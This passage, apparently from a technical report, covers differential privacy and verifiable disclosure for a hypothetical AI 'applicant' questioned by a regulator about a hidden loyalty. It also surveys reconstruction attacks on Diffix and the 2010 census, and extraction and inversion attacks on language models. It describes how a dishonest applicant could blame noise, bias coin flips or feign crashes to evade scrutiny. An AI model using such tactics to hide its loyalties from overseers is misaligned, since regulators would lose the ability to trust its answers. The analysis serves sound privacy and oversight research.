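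Later researchers have removed most of the extra privacy loss. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes which ways of counting privacy loss allow fully adaptive questions without adding to the total. Two of these are plain addition of ε and Gaussian differential privacy. Gaussian differential privacy measures a loss by a number μ, meaning that telling two neighbours apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are μ apart. The total μ for several answers is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. If the applicant adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of 100 totals, each answer has μ = 0.1 and the whole series has μ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Someone who knows everything else about the applicant but starts out undecided about attitude 417 could then guess it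 correctly at most 69% of the time.

The most precise accounts track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, but they do not always hold when a questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. One question may carry a small risk of a large leak and another a large risk of a small leak, so neither is simply worse for privacy. By using the earlier answers to choose between them, the questioner can learn more than the account allows. Regehr and colleagues show that a widely used filter of this kind, with a budget in ε and δ, can fail for this reason, but that the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a slowly growing (polylogarithmic) factor. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) studies the same problem and extends the central limit theorem to adaptively chosen questions, which helps approximate the loss over a long series.

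A filter that considers only the privacy loss assigned to each question also helps an applicant worried about suspicion. Its refusals are simulatable, because anybody with the log can add up the assigned losses and predict when it will halt. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) gives up some of this simplicity to save budget. Its filter counts the loss from the answers actually given, so a series whose evidence mostly cancelled would leave more of the budget. But the decision to halt then depends on the answers and can itself leak information, so the filter has to account for that loss as well.

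An applicant that doesn't know how many questions are coming can also use half of its remaining budget on each one, as Dwork suggests for computations of unknown length. The budget never runs out, but the answers soon become useless. With a starting budget of 1, the tenth answer gets about 0.001, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 1,450, more than the number of attitudes the applicant has.

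### When the secret is the question

Everything so far has hidden one attitude inside a total of 1,000. The regulator's main question, whether the applicant is loyal to the seventh bank, concerns a single content, so there are no others to hide it among.

The applicant could use randomised response. At ε = 0.1, its answer would be right 52.5% of the time. A regulator with a 10% suspicion would raise it to 10.9% after a yes and lower it to about 9.1% after a no, learning almost nothing either way. To be right 99% of the time, the applicant needs ε = ln 99, or about 4.6. A yes would then raise the regulator's suspicion from 10% to 92% and a no would lower it to 0.1%, which makes the answer useful but also means it is no longer private.

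Asking repeatedly doesn't help. The regulator would need about 2,200 answers at ε = 0.1 for a majority vote among them to be right 99% of the time, and by simple addition those answers would use about 220 of the privacy budget. For the same accuracy, one answer at ε = 4.6 would use much less of the privacy budget.

The reservation price has a similar problem. If two minds count as neighbours whenever they differ only in price, the noise has to hide a difference of up to 1,023, and at ε = 0.1 its standard deviation would be over 14,000. The applicant could settle for hiding differences of up to 10, which needs a standard deviation of about 140. The members would then learn roughly what it charges but not the exact figure. This compromise doesn't work for a loyalty, because no bank lies between the seventh and the eighth.

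Vadhan says that differential privacy is unachievable when the purpose is to act on one specific individual, such as a potential terrorist or a promising customer. It works for a regulator who wants to know how common hidden loyalties are. A thousand applicants could each answer with randomised response, or a trusted party could add noise to the number of yeses. Either way, the regulator would get a good estimate of the rate but still not know whether to approve any particular applicant.

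A disclosure budget in ε suits questions about many small contents, such as whether the applicant is broadly cautious. But the questions that matter most to a regulator may be about one large content. This is probably the most serious limit on such a budget.

### Proving that the noise is honest

Randomized answers give a dishonest applicant an excuse. It can deny a loyalty it has and blame the coin flips, or report a flattering total and blame the noise.

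Stronger noise also makes cheating more effective. Suppose the regulator polls 1,000 minds by randomised response at ε = 0.1 and corrects the count for the coin flips. The correction magnifies each reply, so a mind that ignores its coins and always says yes adds about 10.5 to the estimated total, while an honest mind whose true answer is yes adds 1 on average. In *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*, Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa designed polls in which a cheat can't affect the tally by more than one vote, and respondents keep their privacy even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

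The usual remedy is to toss coins that neither side controls:

1. The applicant commits to a random string a.
2. The questioner sends a random string b.
3. The applicant combines a and b into a new random string and uses it to generate the noise.
4. The applicant publishes the noisy answer, with a zero-knowledge proof that its committed state, the committed a and the public b produce exactly that answer.

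The applicant commits to a before seeing b, so it can't choose favourable noise, and the questioner can't subtract the noise because it never sees a. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses this arrangement between a client and a server. Privacy holds if the published answer is independent of the server's string when both sides draw their strings honestly.

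The public statement is now that a certain program, run on the sealed state with properly drawn noise, returned 618. The true total stays in the witness. The statement still leaks some information, but ε limits how much.

Other designs differ mainly in where the noise comes from. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the prover and verifier jointly generate noise that stays inside a commitment. *PAC to the Future* (2026) uses PAC privacy, a different measure that fits the noise to the mechanism and the data. The server derives the noise from a seed because the proof system handles only deterministic programs. The server also proves the result without revealing the noise's parameters.

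*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) constructs such proofs for counts and histograms. It also shows that if both the prover and the verifier have unlimited computing power, no scheme can guarantee both that the proof hides the data and that a false proof fails. As with other proofs, an applicant with long-lived secrets should let only the second guarantee, soundness, depend on computational limits. *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2020) does this for a group that wants to publish its average. The proofs don't weaken the privacy guarantee, and only the correctness of the result depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard.

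Their protocol would also suit the poll of many minds. Each participant exchanges random numbers with a few others. In each pair, one adds the shared number to their value and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the average. Each participant then adds a little independent noise, which stays in the average. With n honest participants, the variance of the result is only n/(n − 1) times what a trusted party would need.

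Two loopholes remain in the four-step procedure. First, the applicant sees the answer before the questioner does, so it could pretend to crash whenever the coin flips make the answer unfavourable. The questioner can prevent this by announcing in advance that it will treat an unfinished proof as the unfavourable answer, though this also penalises an applicant that really does crash. Second, someone who can restore the applicant to its state just after step 1 can send a different b each time, collect many noisy versions of the same answer, and average out the noise, while the applicant records only one use of its privacy budget.

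Under the relaxed definition, the applicant can avoid joint coins by cutting off the Laplace noise at a fixed distance and proving that its true total lies within that distance of the noisy figure. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the cut-off has to be about 109, so the applicant would prove that its total is within 109 of, say, 618. The guarantee holds even if the applicant didn't draw its noise honestly. Cheating would damage its own privacy and could only shift the range, which would still contain the true total. The drawback is that the range is 218 wide, whereas 95% of ordinary noisy answers at this ε would be within 30 of the truth.

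### Contents that go together

The definition compares minds that differ in only one content. Critics object that real contents come in clusters, so a mind that differed in one attitude would probably differ in many.

In the earlier model, a cautious mind has about 90 cautious attitudes to risk out of 100, and a bold mind has about 10. The insurer asks how many are cautious, and the applicant adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to the answer. The noise is much smaller than the gap between 90 and 10, so the insurer identifies the mind's temperament about 99% of the time. It can then guess any single attitude with about 89% accuracy, although according to the table, an answer at ε = 0.1 should move a belief from 50% to 52.5% at most.

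The calculation behind the table is correct only if the rest of the mind gives no clue to the attitude being inferred. The usual defence is that differential privacy never guaranteed more. Vadhan gives the example of a study showing that smoking is linked to lung cancer. After the study, anyone who knows that you smoke will think you are more likely to get cancer, but they would think so even if you had not taken part. Similarly, the insurer would have reached almost the same conclusion about attitude 417 if that one attitude had been reversed before the applicant answered.

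Dwork argues that no useful database could offer a stronger privacy guarantee. Suppose someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals average heights, that person can work out Turing's height, whether or not he is in the database.

This defence is much stronger for a study than for a mind. The smoker can't reasonably complain about what other people's records reveal, and the point of the study was to learn about the population. But all 100 attitudes to risk belong to the applicant, who could have kept the whole cluster private and may have wanted to hide the cluster itself.

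Differential privacy does protect clusters of related contents, but more weakly than single contents. If the guarantee is ε for two minds that differ in one content, it is kε for two that differ in k. Suppose two attitudes always go together and the applicant uses randomised response with ε = ln 3 for each, so that each report is true with probability 3/4. A mind with two yeses reports two yeses 9 times in 16, and a mind with two noes does so once in 16. The ratio is 9, so the privacy loss for the pair is ln 9, or twice ln 3.

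If a loyalty shifts only ten lending attitudes, releasing a total at ε = 0.1 gives it a privacy loss of at most 1. This is acceptable, since it raises a 1% suspicion to at most 2.7%. A temperament that could shift all 100 attitudes would have a privacy loss of up to 10, which would make the guarantee meaningless. To reduce that loss to 0.1, the applicant would have to release the total at ε = 0.001, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,400 on a number between 0 and 100. The relaxed definition reaches its limit sooner. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it guarantees nothing between minds that differ in more than about 138 contents.

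The applicant has to decide which clusters to protect before it decides how much of the privacy budget each proof uses. Those who study digital minds most closely may know the clusters better than the applicant does.

### A budget in units of information

An information budget doesn't depend on dividing the mind into separate contents. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built one in October for people who use a cloud-based AI model to answer questions about private documents. They call it a leakage ledger.

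A small model on the user's own device reads the document. The cloud model sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. For each token, the cloud model sends the probabilities it would use on public information alone. The device shifts them towards what the document supports, picks a token, and counts the size of the shift against the privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the device picks the remaining tokens from the public probabilities. The cloud receives only pieces of the answer itself.

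The ledger measures information in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 only limits the cloud's chance of guessing it to 34%, up from one in a million. Like a budget in average bits, it allows a system that reveals the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. A budget of 16 guarantees nothing, and holding the chance of a correct guess to one in a thousand requires a budget of 0.006 nats.

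Yuan and colleagues warn that a ledger budget is not interchangeable with ε, although both use natural logarithms. Pure differential privacy with ε = 4 between any two codes would allow a chance of at most about 55 in a million.

They also tested the ledger by planting a six-digit code in documents and asking for it. Without a budget, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers. With budgets of 4 and 16 nats, it never did, though at 16 nats this was only an observation, not a guarantee. In an older design, the small model sends drafts for the cloud to check. The code never appeared in that design's answers, but rejected drafts carried it to the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions, which an audit of the answers alone would have missed.

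Limiting disclosure reduced accuracy when the answer depended on the private data. On school arithmetic problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud, working with the cloud raised the small model's accuracy from 41% to 83% and used an average of 72 nats of privacy budget per answer. A budget of 16 nats removed the benefit, while 64 nats preserved about two-thirds of it. In a simpler design, the cloud wrote a program without seeing the numbers and the device ran it privately, which got 69% of the problems right and disclosed nothing.

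The budgets for separate answers add up, as they do with ε. Ten answers about one document at 4 nats each can reveal up to 40 nats in total, so Yuan and colleagues advise keeping one ledger per document. The equivalent for the applicant would be one ledger for the whole mind.

Each kind of budget allows a leak that the other would prevent. If the applicant published all 1,000 attitudes by randomised response at ln 3, and the attitudes were independent, a reader who started out undecided about an attitude could become at most 75% sure of it, but the whole list would convey about 131 nats. A ledger with a budget of 4 nats would rule out that list, but would let the applicant reveal any five attitudes exactly, including the ones it most wanted to hide.

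Correlation is less of a problem for the ledger, because the same total also covers whatever a questioner infers indirectly. Small secrets are still hard to protect. The insurer starts with an even chance of guessing whether the applicant is cautious or bold, and keeping that chance at or below 60% would require a budget of about 0.02 nats for all the insurer's questions together.

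## Reconstruction attacks on real databases

European data-protection law considers only the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, so a company can argue that it may ignore reconstruction attacks that exist only as theorems. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) attacked a commercial product to weaken that argument.

### Diffix and its noise

Diffix, a product of the startup Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a private database and answers any number of questions with slightly inaccurate counts. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes it as an attempt to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theorems suggest is necessary.

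Aircloak designed Diffix so that analysts could not average away its noise by repeating or rewording a question. Each condition in a question, such as "lives in ZIP code 48828", adds two random numbers to the count, each with a standard deviation of 1. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a description of the system by its developers, calls them static and dynamic noise. Static noise depends only on the condition, so repeating a question gives the same noise. Dynamic noise also depends on which people the question counts. If two groups differ by one person, their dynamic noise differs, which makes it harder to isolate that person by subtracting one count from the other.

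Diffix also suppresses very small counts and rejects many kinds of question. The random-subset attack looked impractical against it, because an analyst who wanted the total for 500 arbitrary people would have to list them all. Each name would add its own noise, so the total noise would grow with the square root of the number of people, which is enough to defeat the efficient attacks.

### Recovering every loan

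Cohen and Nissim needed short questions that would each pick out an apparently random half of the database, so they used arithmetic on the clients' identification numbers. For example, a question could double each client's number, raise the result to the power 0.7, and count the client only if the third decimal digit was below 5. The result is 333.0459… for client 2007, who is left out, and 334.3226… for client 2018, who is counted. Diffix treated the whole formula as a simple condition and added little noise. Cohen and Nissim could ask 3,500 different questions by changing the multiplier, the power and the digit.

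They knew the client numbers in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status. They attacked four groups of clients, with 73, 110, 130 and 142 entries, and asked 3,500 questions about each. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of each group's size. Because Diffix's noise had no fixed limit, they used the linear-programming attack to find the solution whose totals came closest to its answers. All 455 results were correct.

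They could have used fewer questions. In simulations with 100 clients and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 95% only once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. The calculation never took more than four seconds on a laptop.

Aircloak had invited attacks through a bounty programme, and Cohen and Nissim worked in its test environment. The attacker needs to know the client numbers beforehand, but may be able to find them with the same method. In another simulation, the method found 11 of the 12 client numbers in use within a range of about 100, with no false positives.

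Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a second bounty programme, in which Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked a table of taxi rides. They used the latitude where each ride began in place of the client number. The new rule did not cover that column because many rides in the full table had the same latitude, but the researchers could choose about 450 rides whose latitudes all differed. They worked out with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by cash or card. A related attack rebuilt social security numbers one digit at a time and got about 90% of them completely right. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions.

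These attacks suggest that giving vaguer answers to long or suspicious-looking questions would not protect the applicant for the fund, because a short formula can pick out a group as arbitrary as any list could. If the applicant let its questioners submit any program as a test, they would also have more freedom than Diffix's users.

### What the noise gave away

The noise itself could also reveal a secret. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, imagine an attacker who wants to know whether a man called Bob has HIV. Bob is the only person in the database who is 37 and lives in ZIP code 48828. Diffix won't count a group of one, so the attacker asks two broader questions:

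- How many people in 48828 do not have HIV?
- How many people in 48828 who are not 37 do not have HIV?

If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him. The two groups are identical, so most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, only the first count includes him, so Diffix draws different dynamic noise for each count and the gap between the answers varies much more. For an attacker who knows five facts about Bob, the variance of the gap is 2 if he has HIV and 12 if he doesn't. The attacker can see how widely the gap varies by repeating the comparison with other facts about Bob.

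On four datasets, this attack was right about 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gadotti and colleagues improved it by adding conditions that exclude nobody, such as "is not 15" in a database of adults. Each added condition changes the noise but not the group, so the attacker can measure the same gap many times. The measurements are almost equal if Bob has HIV and vary widely if he doesn't.

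The improved attack was right for 91% to 97% of the people it classified as vulnerable, which was nearly everyone. It needed a median of 304 questions per person. Another version used at most 32 questions and was right 91.7% of the time, but it could target only 55% of people. Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own implementation of Diffix, with an attacker who knew 6 to 40 facts about each person. Aircloak objected that real datasets rarely meet the original attack's assumptions. The improved version needs weaker assumptions and checks whether they hold.

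Diffix's noise and a refusal that depends on the true answer both leak information because the secret affects something the questioner can see. The applicant would make the same mistake if it generated noise from the attitudes that a question counted. It could safely generate the noise from the question's wording and a secret key instead, as long as it deducted from its privacy budget for every rewording.

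### Letting a program find the questions

The attacks on Diffix took ingenuity, which might reassure an applicant whose questioners are not cryptographers. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022), in *QuerySnout*, removed much of this protection with a program that finds revealing questions automatically. The program needs a copy of the query system's software and some data similar to the private database. It works as follows:

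1. It builds thousands of practice databases that include the target person, choosing the target's secret in each one by coin toss.
2. It writes 100 random lists of 100 questions each and puts them to the practice databases.
3. For each list, it trains a simple classifier to predict the secret from the answers. The list's score depends on how often the predictions are right.
4. It keeps the best lists, makes random changes to them and tests them again, for up to 200 rounds.
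5. It puts the winning list to the real database.

On three datasets protected by Diffix, QuerySnout's attacks were right 78% to 80% of the time. The original attack by Gadotti and colleagues, without the extra conditions, was right 73% to 77% of the time on the same data. When the attacker knew everything in the database except the one secret, QuerySnout's accuracy rose to between 88% and 92%. Against TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to share census data, QuerySnout was right about 85% of the time, or 97% to 99% when the attacker had that extra knowledge. Limiting the attacker to ten questions only lowered QuerySnout's accuracy against Diffix to 69%.

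*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the search 18 times faster by improving a single list of questions instead of 100. At each step, the program replaces the question that contributes least to the prediction. It reached an accuracy of 80% to 83% against Diffix on the same datasets. Almost all of this accuracy came from pairs of questions like the two about Bob, which the program found on its own.

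Stevanoski and colleagues then repeated the search with Aircloak's patches switched on. The program got around some of them and was still right 75% to 82% of the time, or 76% to 84% when it could use a wider range of questions. Accuracy also differed by tens of percentage points from one person to another, so a system that looks tolerable on average may be useless for some of the most exposed people.

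*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a more drastic approach in a later version of Diffix, which no longer lets analysts specify which people an answer includes. Stevanoski and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks known attacks like theirs, but say it also makes the system far less useful. The applicant faces the same trade-off if it lets questioners ask for only a few fixed kinds of total.

Creţu and colleagues also tested their program on a simple system with Laplace noise and a fixed privacy budget. They proved that the best attack spends the entire budget on the one question that isolates the target. That attack fails only if the noise moves the answer past the midpoint between 0 and 1, so its accuracy is

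1 − ½·e^(−ε/2).

The best possible attack accuracy is 70% for a total ε of 1, 96% for 5 and 99.7% for 10. QuerySnout came close to this limit at 5 and 10. A faster search or a cleverer attacker could not exceed it, which is a large advantage over Diffix's defences. However, a total ε of 5 or 10 protects very little.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes a fixed set of tables, many of them about small areas, and doesn't let the public choose questions about individual records. After the 2010 census, the Bureau's own researchers tried to work backwards from the tables to the people counted in them.

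*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) explains the method. The number of residents of each possible kind is an unknown. Each published count gives an equation, because the relevant unknowns must add up to that count. A solver then looks for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations.

On a block with three residents, the tables might show a 30-year-old woman, a 70-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man. If they also show that exactly one resident is Hispanic and that this person is 30, then the 70-year-old woman is not Hispanic. Anyone who knows that Ruth is the only 70-year-old woman on the block can learn her ethnicity from the tables, although none of them includes her name.

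Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) reports that the Bureau's researchers claimed they could correctly name 179 million people, about 58% of the population, by combining a reconstruction with an accurate outside file. Cohen and Nissim say the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census largely because of concern about such attacks.

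Muralidhar objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that the Bureau's researchers used just one. Each reconstruction would attach different identities to the records. On the block of three, the Hispanic resident could be the 30-year-old man or the 30-year-old woman, and a solver might return either version. An attacker who happened to get the true one could not tell that it was true. Muralidhar says the Bureau would need to show that the reconstruction is unique, or at least that most reconstructions give the same person the same identity.

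Some correct matches would also occur by chance. Suppose someone invents residents for a block by picking a sex and an age from 0 to 79 at random. If the block has 50 real residents, spread evenly over the same ages, each invented resident has a 27% chance of matching at least one of them. With 200 residents, the chance is 71%. If 95% of the block is white, guessing "white" for everyone is right 95% of the time. A high match rate is therefore evidence of a leak only if it is higher than the rate someone could achieve without the tables.

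When several reconstructions are possible, a solver can check whether they all agree about a particular person. To check Ruth's ethnicity, the attacker adds a rule that she is Hispanic and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, every reconstruction agrees that she isn't. The same check on the 30-year-old woman finds a solution either way, so the attacker knows not to rely on the first answer. Muralidhar's objection therefore applies to her but not to Ruth, and how much it weakens the 58% figure depends on how many people are like each of them.

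When a fact isn't certain, the attacker can still estimate how likely it is. Mao and colleagues describe a method by Dick and colleagues that trains a program to generate artificial records whose totals match the published ones. The attacker can run it several times from different random starting points. A record that appears in most runs is a safer guess than one that appears only once.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) has a public replication archive, so outsiders can repeat part of the Bureau's work. Checking the matches against people's real answers requires confidential records, but the Bureau's policy allowed the journals' editors and referees to verify those calculations. This makes the arithmetic more trustworthy, but it doesn't answer Muralidhar's objection, because an ordinary attacker couldn't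 check guesses this way.

Mao and colleagues developed DeSIA, a method that uses the solver's check and, when that is inconclusive, estimates the most likely value. They tested it on a file of Census Bureau records, releasing fewer statistics than there were people. They replaced each person's sensitive attribute with a random value so that the attack couldn't succeed by guessing it from other characteristics. At a setting with only one false positive per 1,000 negative cases, DeSIA still found 14% of the positive cases. An attacker couldn't confidently identify most people at this setting, but could be very sure about the rest. This is strong evidence that even a modest set of tables can expose some people, whatever the right figure for the 2010 census may be.

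### From tables of people to one mind

The applicant's 1,000 attitudes resemble the column of loans because each is a yes or a no and can be numbered. Cohen and Nissim's attack succeeded on groups of about 100 loans, which suggests that it would not need an enormous number of attitudes to work on a mind.

Unlike a bank's loans, which come with client numbers, a mind's contents have no identifiers and may not even divide neatly into separate attitudes. There may also be no public template that lists what such a mind contains, as a census form lists what the Census Bureau knows about a resident.

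A questionnaire can supply the missing structure. If a regulator writes 1,000 numbered yes-or-no tests, the applicant's results form a column of bits. If the applicant then proves totals for arbitrary groups of these results, the linear-programming attack applies regardless of how the mind works inside. The lack of a template protects only contents that no test covers.

Automated searches would be harder to apply to a mind. QuerySnout tuned its attacks on thousands of databases built from similar people's records, but a questioner might have nothing similar to practise on if the mind were one of a kind. If the applicant were a slightly modified version of a widely sold model, the questioner could practise on other versions.

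The published accuracies also leave out the connections between a mind's contents. QuerySnout, QueryCheetah and DeSIA randomised the secrets so that nobody could predict them from other facts. This was the right way to measure what each system leaked, but a real questioner would use any correlations available, so the figures may understate how much someone could infer about the applicant.

These experiments are less relevant to the hidden loyalty, because the attackers had to separate Bob's diagnosis from many others, whereas a questioner can ask about the loyalty directly.

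A questioner could use every proved statement as a firm constraint, which Diffix's answers did not allow. Those answers were noisy and could be wrong by any amount, so an attacker could only judge what was probable. To investigate the seventh bank, the questioner would ask a solver for any state of mind that fits every proved statement but lacks that loyalty. If no such state exists, the statements together prove the loyalty, even though the applicant never agreed to prove it. Solvers can often do this when the statements are simple totals, but the search would probably take far too long for statements about the behaviour of a large neural network.

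The applicant could run the same check on its past answers, but it might find the problem too late. Aircloak could patch Diffix after each bounty programme because the attackers had been working on test data. The applicant has only one set of secrets, and a new rule would protect only those it had not yet revealed.

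## Experiments on AI models and on people

An attacker who completely reconstructs a bank's table of loans has the status of each loan. It is less clear what would count as a complete reconstruction of a mind. A questioner might recover a specific secret, such as the applicant's hidden loyalty. It might learn to predict the applicant's behaviour without knowing what produces it. Or it might copy all or much of the applicant's state.

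Researchers have had some success with each of these on AI models, and they have searched people's memories for specific secrets. The answers in these experiments came without proofs, so the questioners had to work with replies that could be noisy, incomplete or false.

### One layer of a commercial model

The clearest case of copied contents is in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, where Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the interface OpenAI sold to customers. The queries cost less than $20.

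A language model's last layer is a table of weights that turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model might produce next. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. With enough scores, an outsider can work out how long the list is and what the table does to it. The list has 1,024 numbers in OpenAI's ada and 2,048 in babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both lengths. The researchers also measured the list in two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld the results at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not extract it.

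In LLaMA 7B, an open model of similar design, the last layer has only about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or 2%. In the 65-billion-weight version, it has 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the computation behind it is not linear.

Even the copied layer was not exact. If somebody scrambles the internal list in a reversible way and changes the last layer to undo the scrambling, every output stays the same, so nobody can tell the original and altered models apart from their outputs. Carlini and colleagues showed that this makes it impossible to recover the layer exactly for networks of the usual design. This is an instance of Boreale and Pampaloni's limit on what someone can learn from unlimited questions.

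OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) considers interfaces that show only the most likely tokens. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) show that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/p)/I queries to bring its chance of error down to p, where I is the most information about the target, in bits, that one query can reveal. In their experiments on seven models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when it also saw the token scores, and a few dozen when it saw the model's full thinking process.

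### Imitating a model without copying it

A rival that wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a stolen model that matches the original's performance on some kind of task from one that gives nearly the same output on every possible input, which is much harder to achieve.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) addresses the easier aim for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained BERT, an older open model, on the outputs of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere until it mimicked them accurately. They also trained one network on the outputs of both companies' models. That network cannot be a copy of either model's contents, although it behaves somewhat like both.

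An insurer could also build an imitation from the applicant's replies and ask it any number of new questions, which the applicant's log would not record. This doesn't defeat a disclosure budget, which has already counted the replies used to build the imitation. But the insurer may get more use out of those replies than the applicant expected.

An imitation is also a poor way to find a hidden loyalty. If the applicant favours the seventh bank only when the bank's interests clash with the fund's, and none of the training replies involved such a clash, the imitation will probably behave like an honest manager. It could predict 99% of the applicant's decisions and still be wrong about the few that matter most to the regulator.

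### What a model has just read

A mind's state includes both what it has learned and what it is currently thinking about. A language model's weights hold what it has learned. As the model reads a text, it also computes a hidden state at each token, a list of numbers it uses to predict what comes next. Many steps in this computation discard information when taken alone, which might suggest that the hidden states don't fully preserve the text.

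Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost always lead to different states, even if one looks only at the state for the last token. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any two texts and treat the distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights. The function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.
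2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a page has no area.
3. At least one choice of weights gives the two texts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights have no chance of landing in a set with no volume, and ordinary training steps cannot squeeze the other possibilities into it.

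The researchers also looked for exceptions by comparing the last states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. They found no two that matched. A designer could still create exceptions deliberately, for example by giving two words exactly the same internal code. Nobody could then tell from the states which of the two words the model read.

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different texts of about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a last state. This doesn't establish whether any two texts that people would really write share one.

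The theorem guarantees that a state belongs to one text, but finding that text is a separate problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, describes it as a problem with a single correct answer, where the difficulty is computing that answer efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, from the states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per text on average. They also made no mistakes on 50 ten-token texts with compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Recovery still works when the states contain errors, as long as the errors are less than half the gap between the states that competing tokens would produce.

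Their method needs the states at every position in the text. The last state alone is enough in principle, but the researchers left open how to recover a text from it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which are closer to what an outsider might see. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) presents a way to recover a hidden prompt from such probabilities. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it recovers more texts exactly than earlier methods of its kind but does not guarantee success.

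Each of these answers contains a lot of data. A full set of next-token probabilities contains tens of thousands of numbers, and the states for a 20-token text in GPT-2 Small contain 15,360. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a few yes-or-no proofs would reveal. They are more relevant to protocol leakage, because some of the proof systems that need less computing power show the verifier part of the model's internal computation, which a designer might have assumed an outsider could not interpret. A partial view may not be enough to recover a text, but someone with all of the applicant's states at one layer could probably read the last thing it had been told in confidence.

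Hamburg's data-protection commissioner has argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning does not cover hidden states, and that a company that stores them is in effect storing its users' exact words.

### An agent that answers the same question many times

AI agents already answer series of questions about private data. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sends a patient's medical values to an online diagnostic service. The patient doesn't trust the service with the exact values, so the agent adds noise to whatever it sends. The service can ask for a value repeatedly, or for something that depends on it, such as a body mass index calculated from height and weight.

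The study uses a version of differential privacy in which protection weakens as two values get further apart. The agent divides the range of each value into about 1,000 steps, and ε limits the privacy loss per step. At ε = 0.1, the privacy loss is at most 1 for two values ten steps apart, but the limit rises to 10 for values 100 steps apart, which is almost no protection. This hides a patient's exact blood sugar but not whether it is high or low, so an ε of 0.1 protects much less here than it did for the applicant's attitudes.

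Anshumaan and colleagues compared two policies. Under the first, the agent calculates each answer from the true values and adds fresh noise. Under the second, which they call RootGuard, it adds noise once to each underlying value, or root, and calculates every later answer from the noisy roots.

Suppose the patient is 180 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, and the agent's noisy roots are 183 cm and 78 kg. If the service asks for the height again, it gets 183 again. If it asks for the body mass index, it gets 23.3, which it could have calculated from 183 and 78. Later answers add nothing because they all follow from numbers the service already has. If the agent instead added fresh noise to the true index, 24.7, the service would get new evidence about the true height and weight.

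This also deals with Dwork's objection that a questioner can always reword a question, because the answer comes from the same noisy roots however the service words its request.

To test the policies, the researchers simulated a service that combines all the answers into its best guess at each true value. They used records from a US national health survey and eight medical formulas, each with two to four roots. The table gives the average error of the service's guesses, as a percentage of the true values. The service had each value's distribution in the population, spread its queries over all the roots, and always ended with one more request for everything the diagnosis required.

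| ε per step | Noisy roots reused, any number of queries | Fresh noise, 1 query | Fresh noise, 16 queries | Reused error ÷ fresh error at 16 queries |
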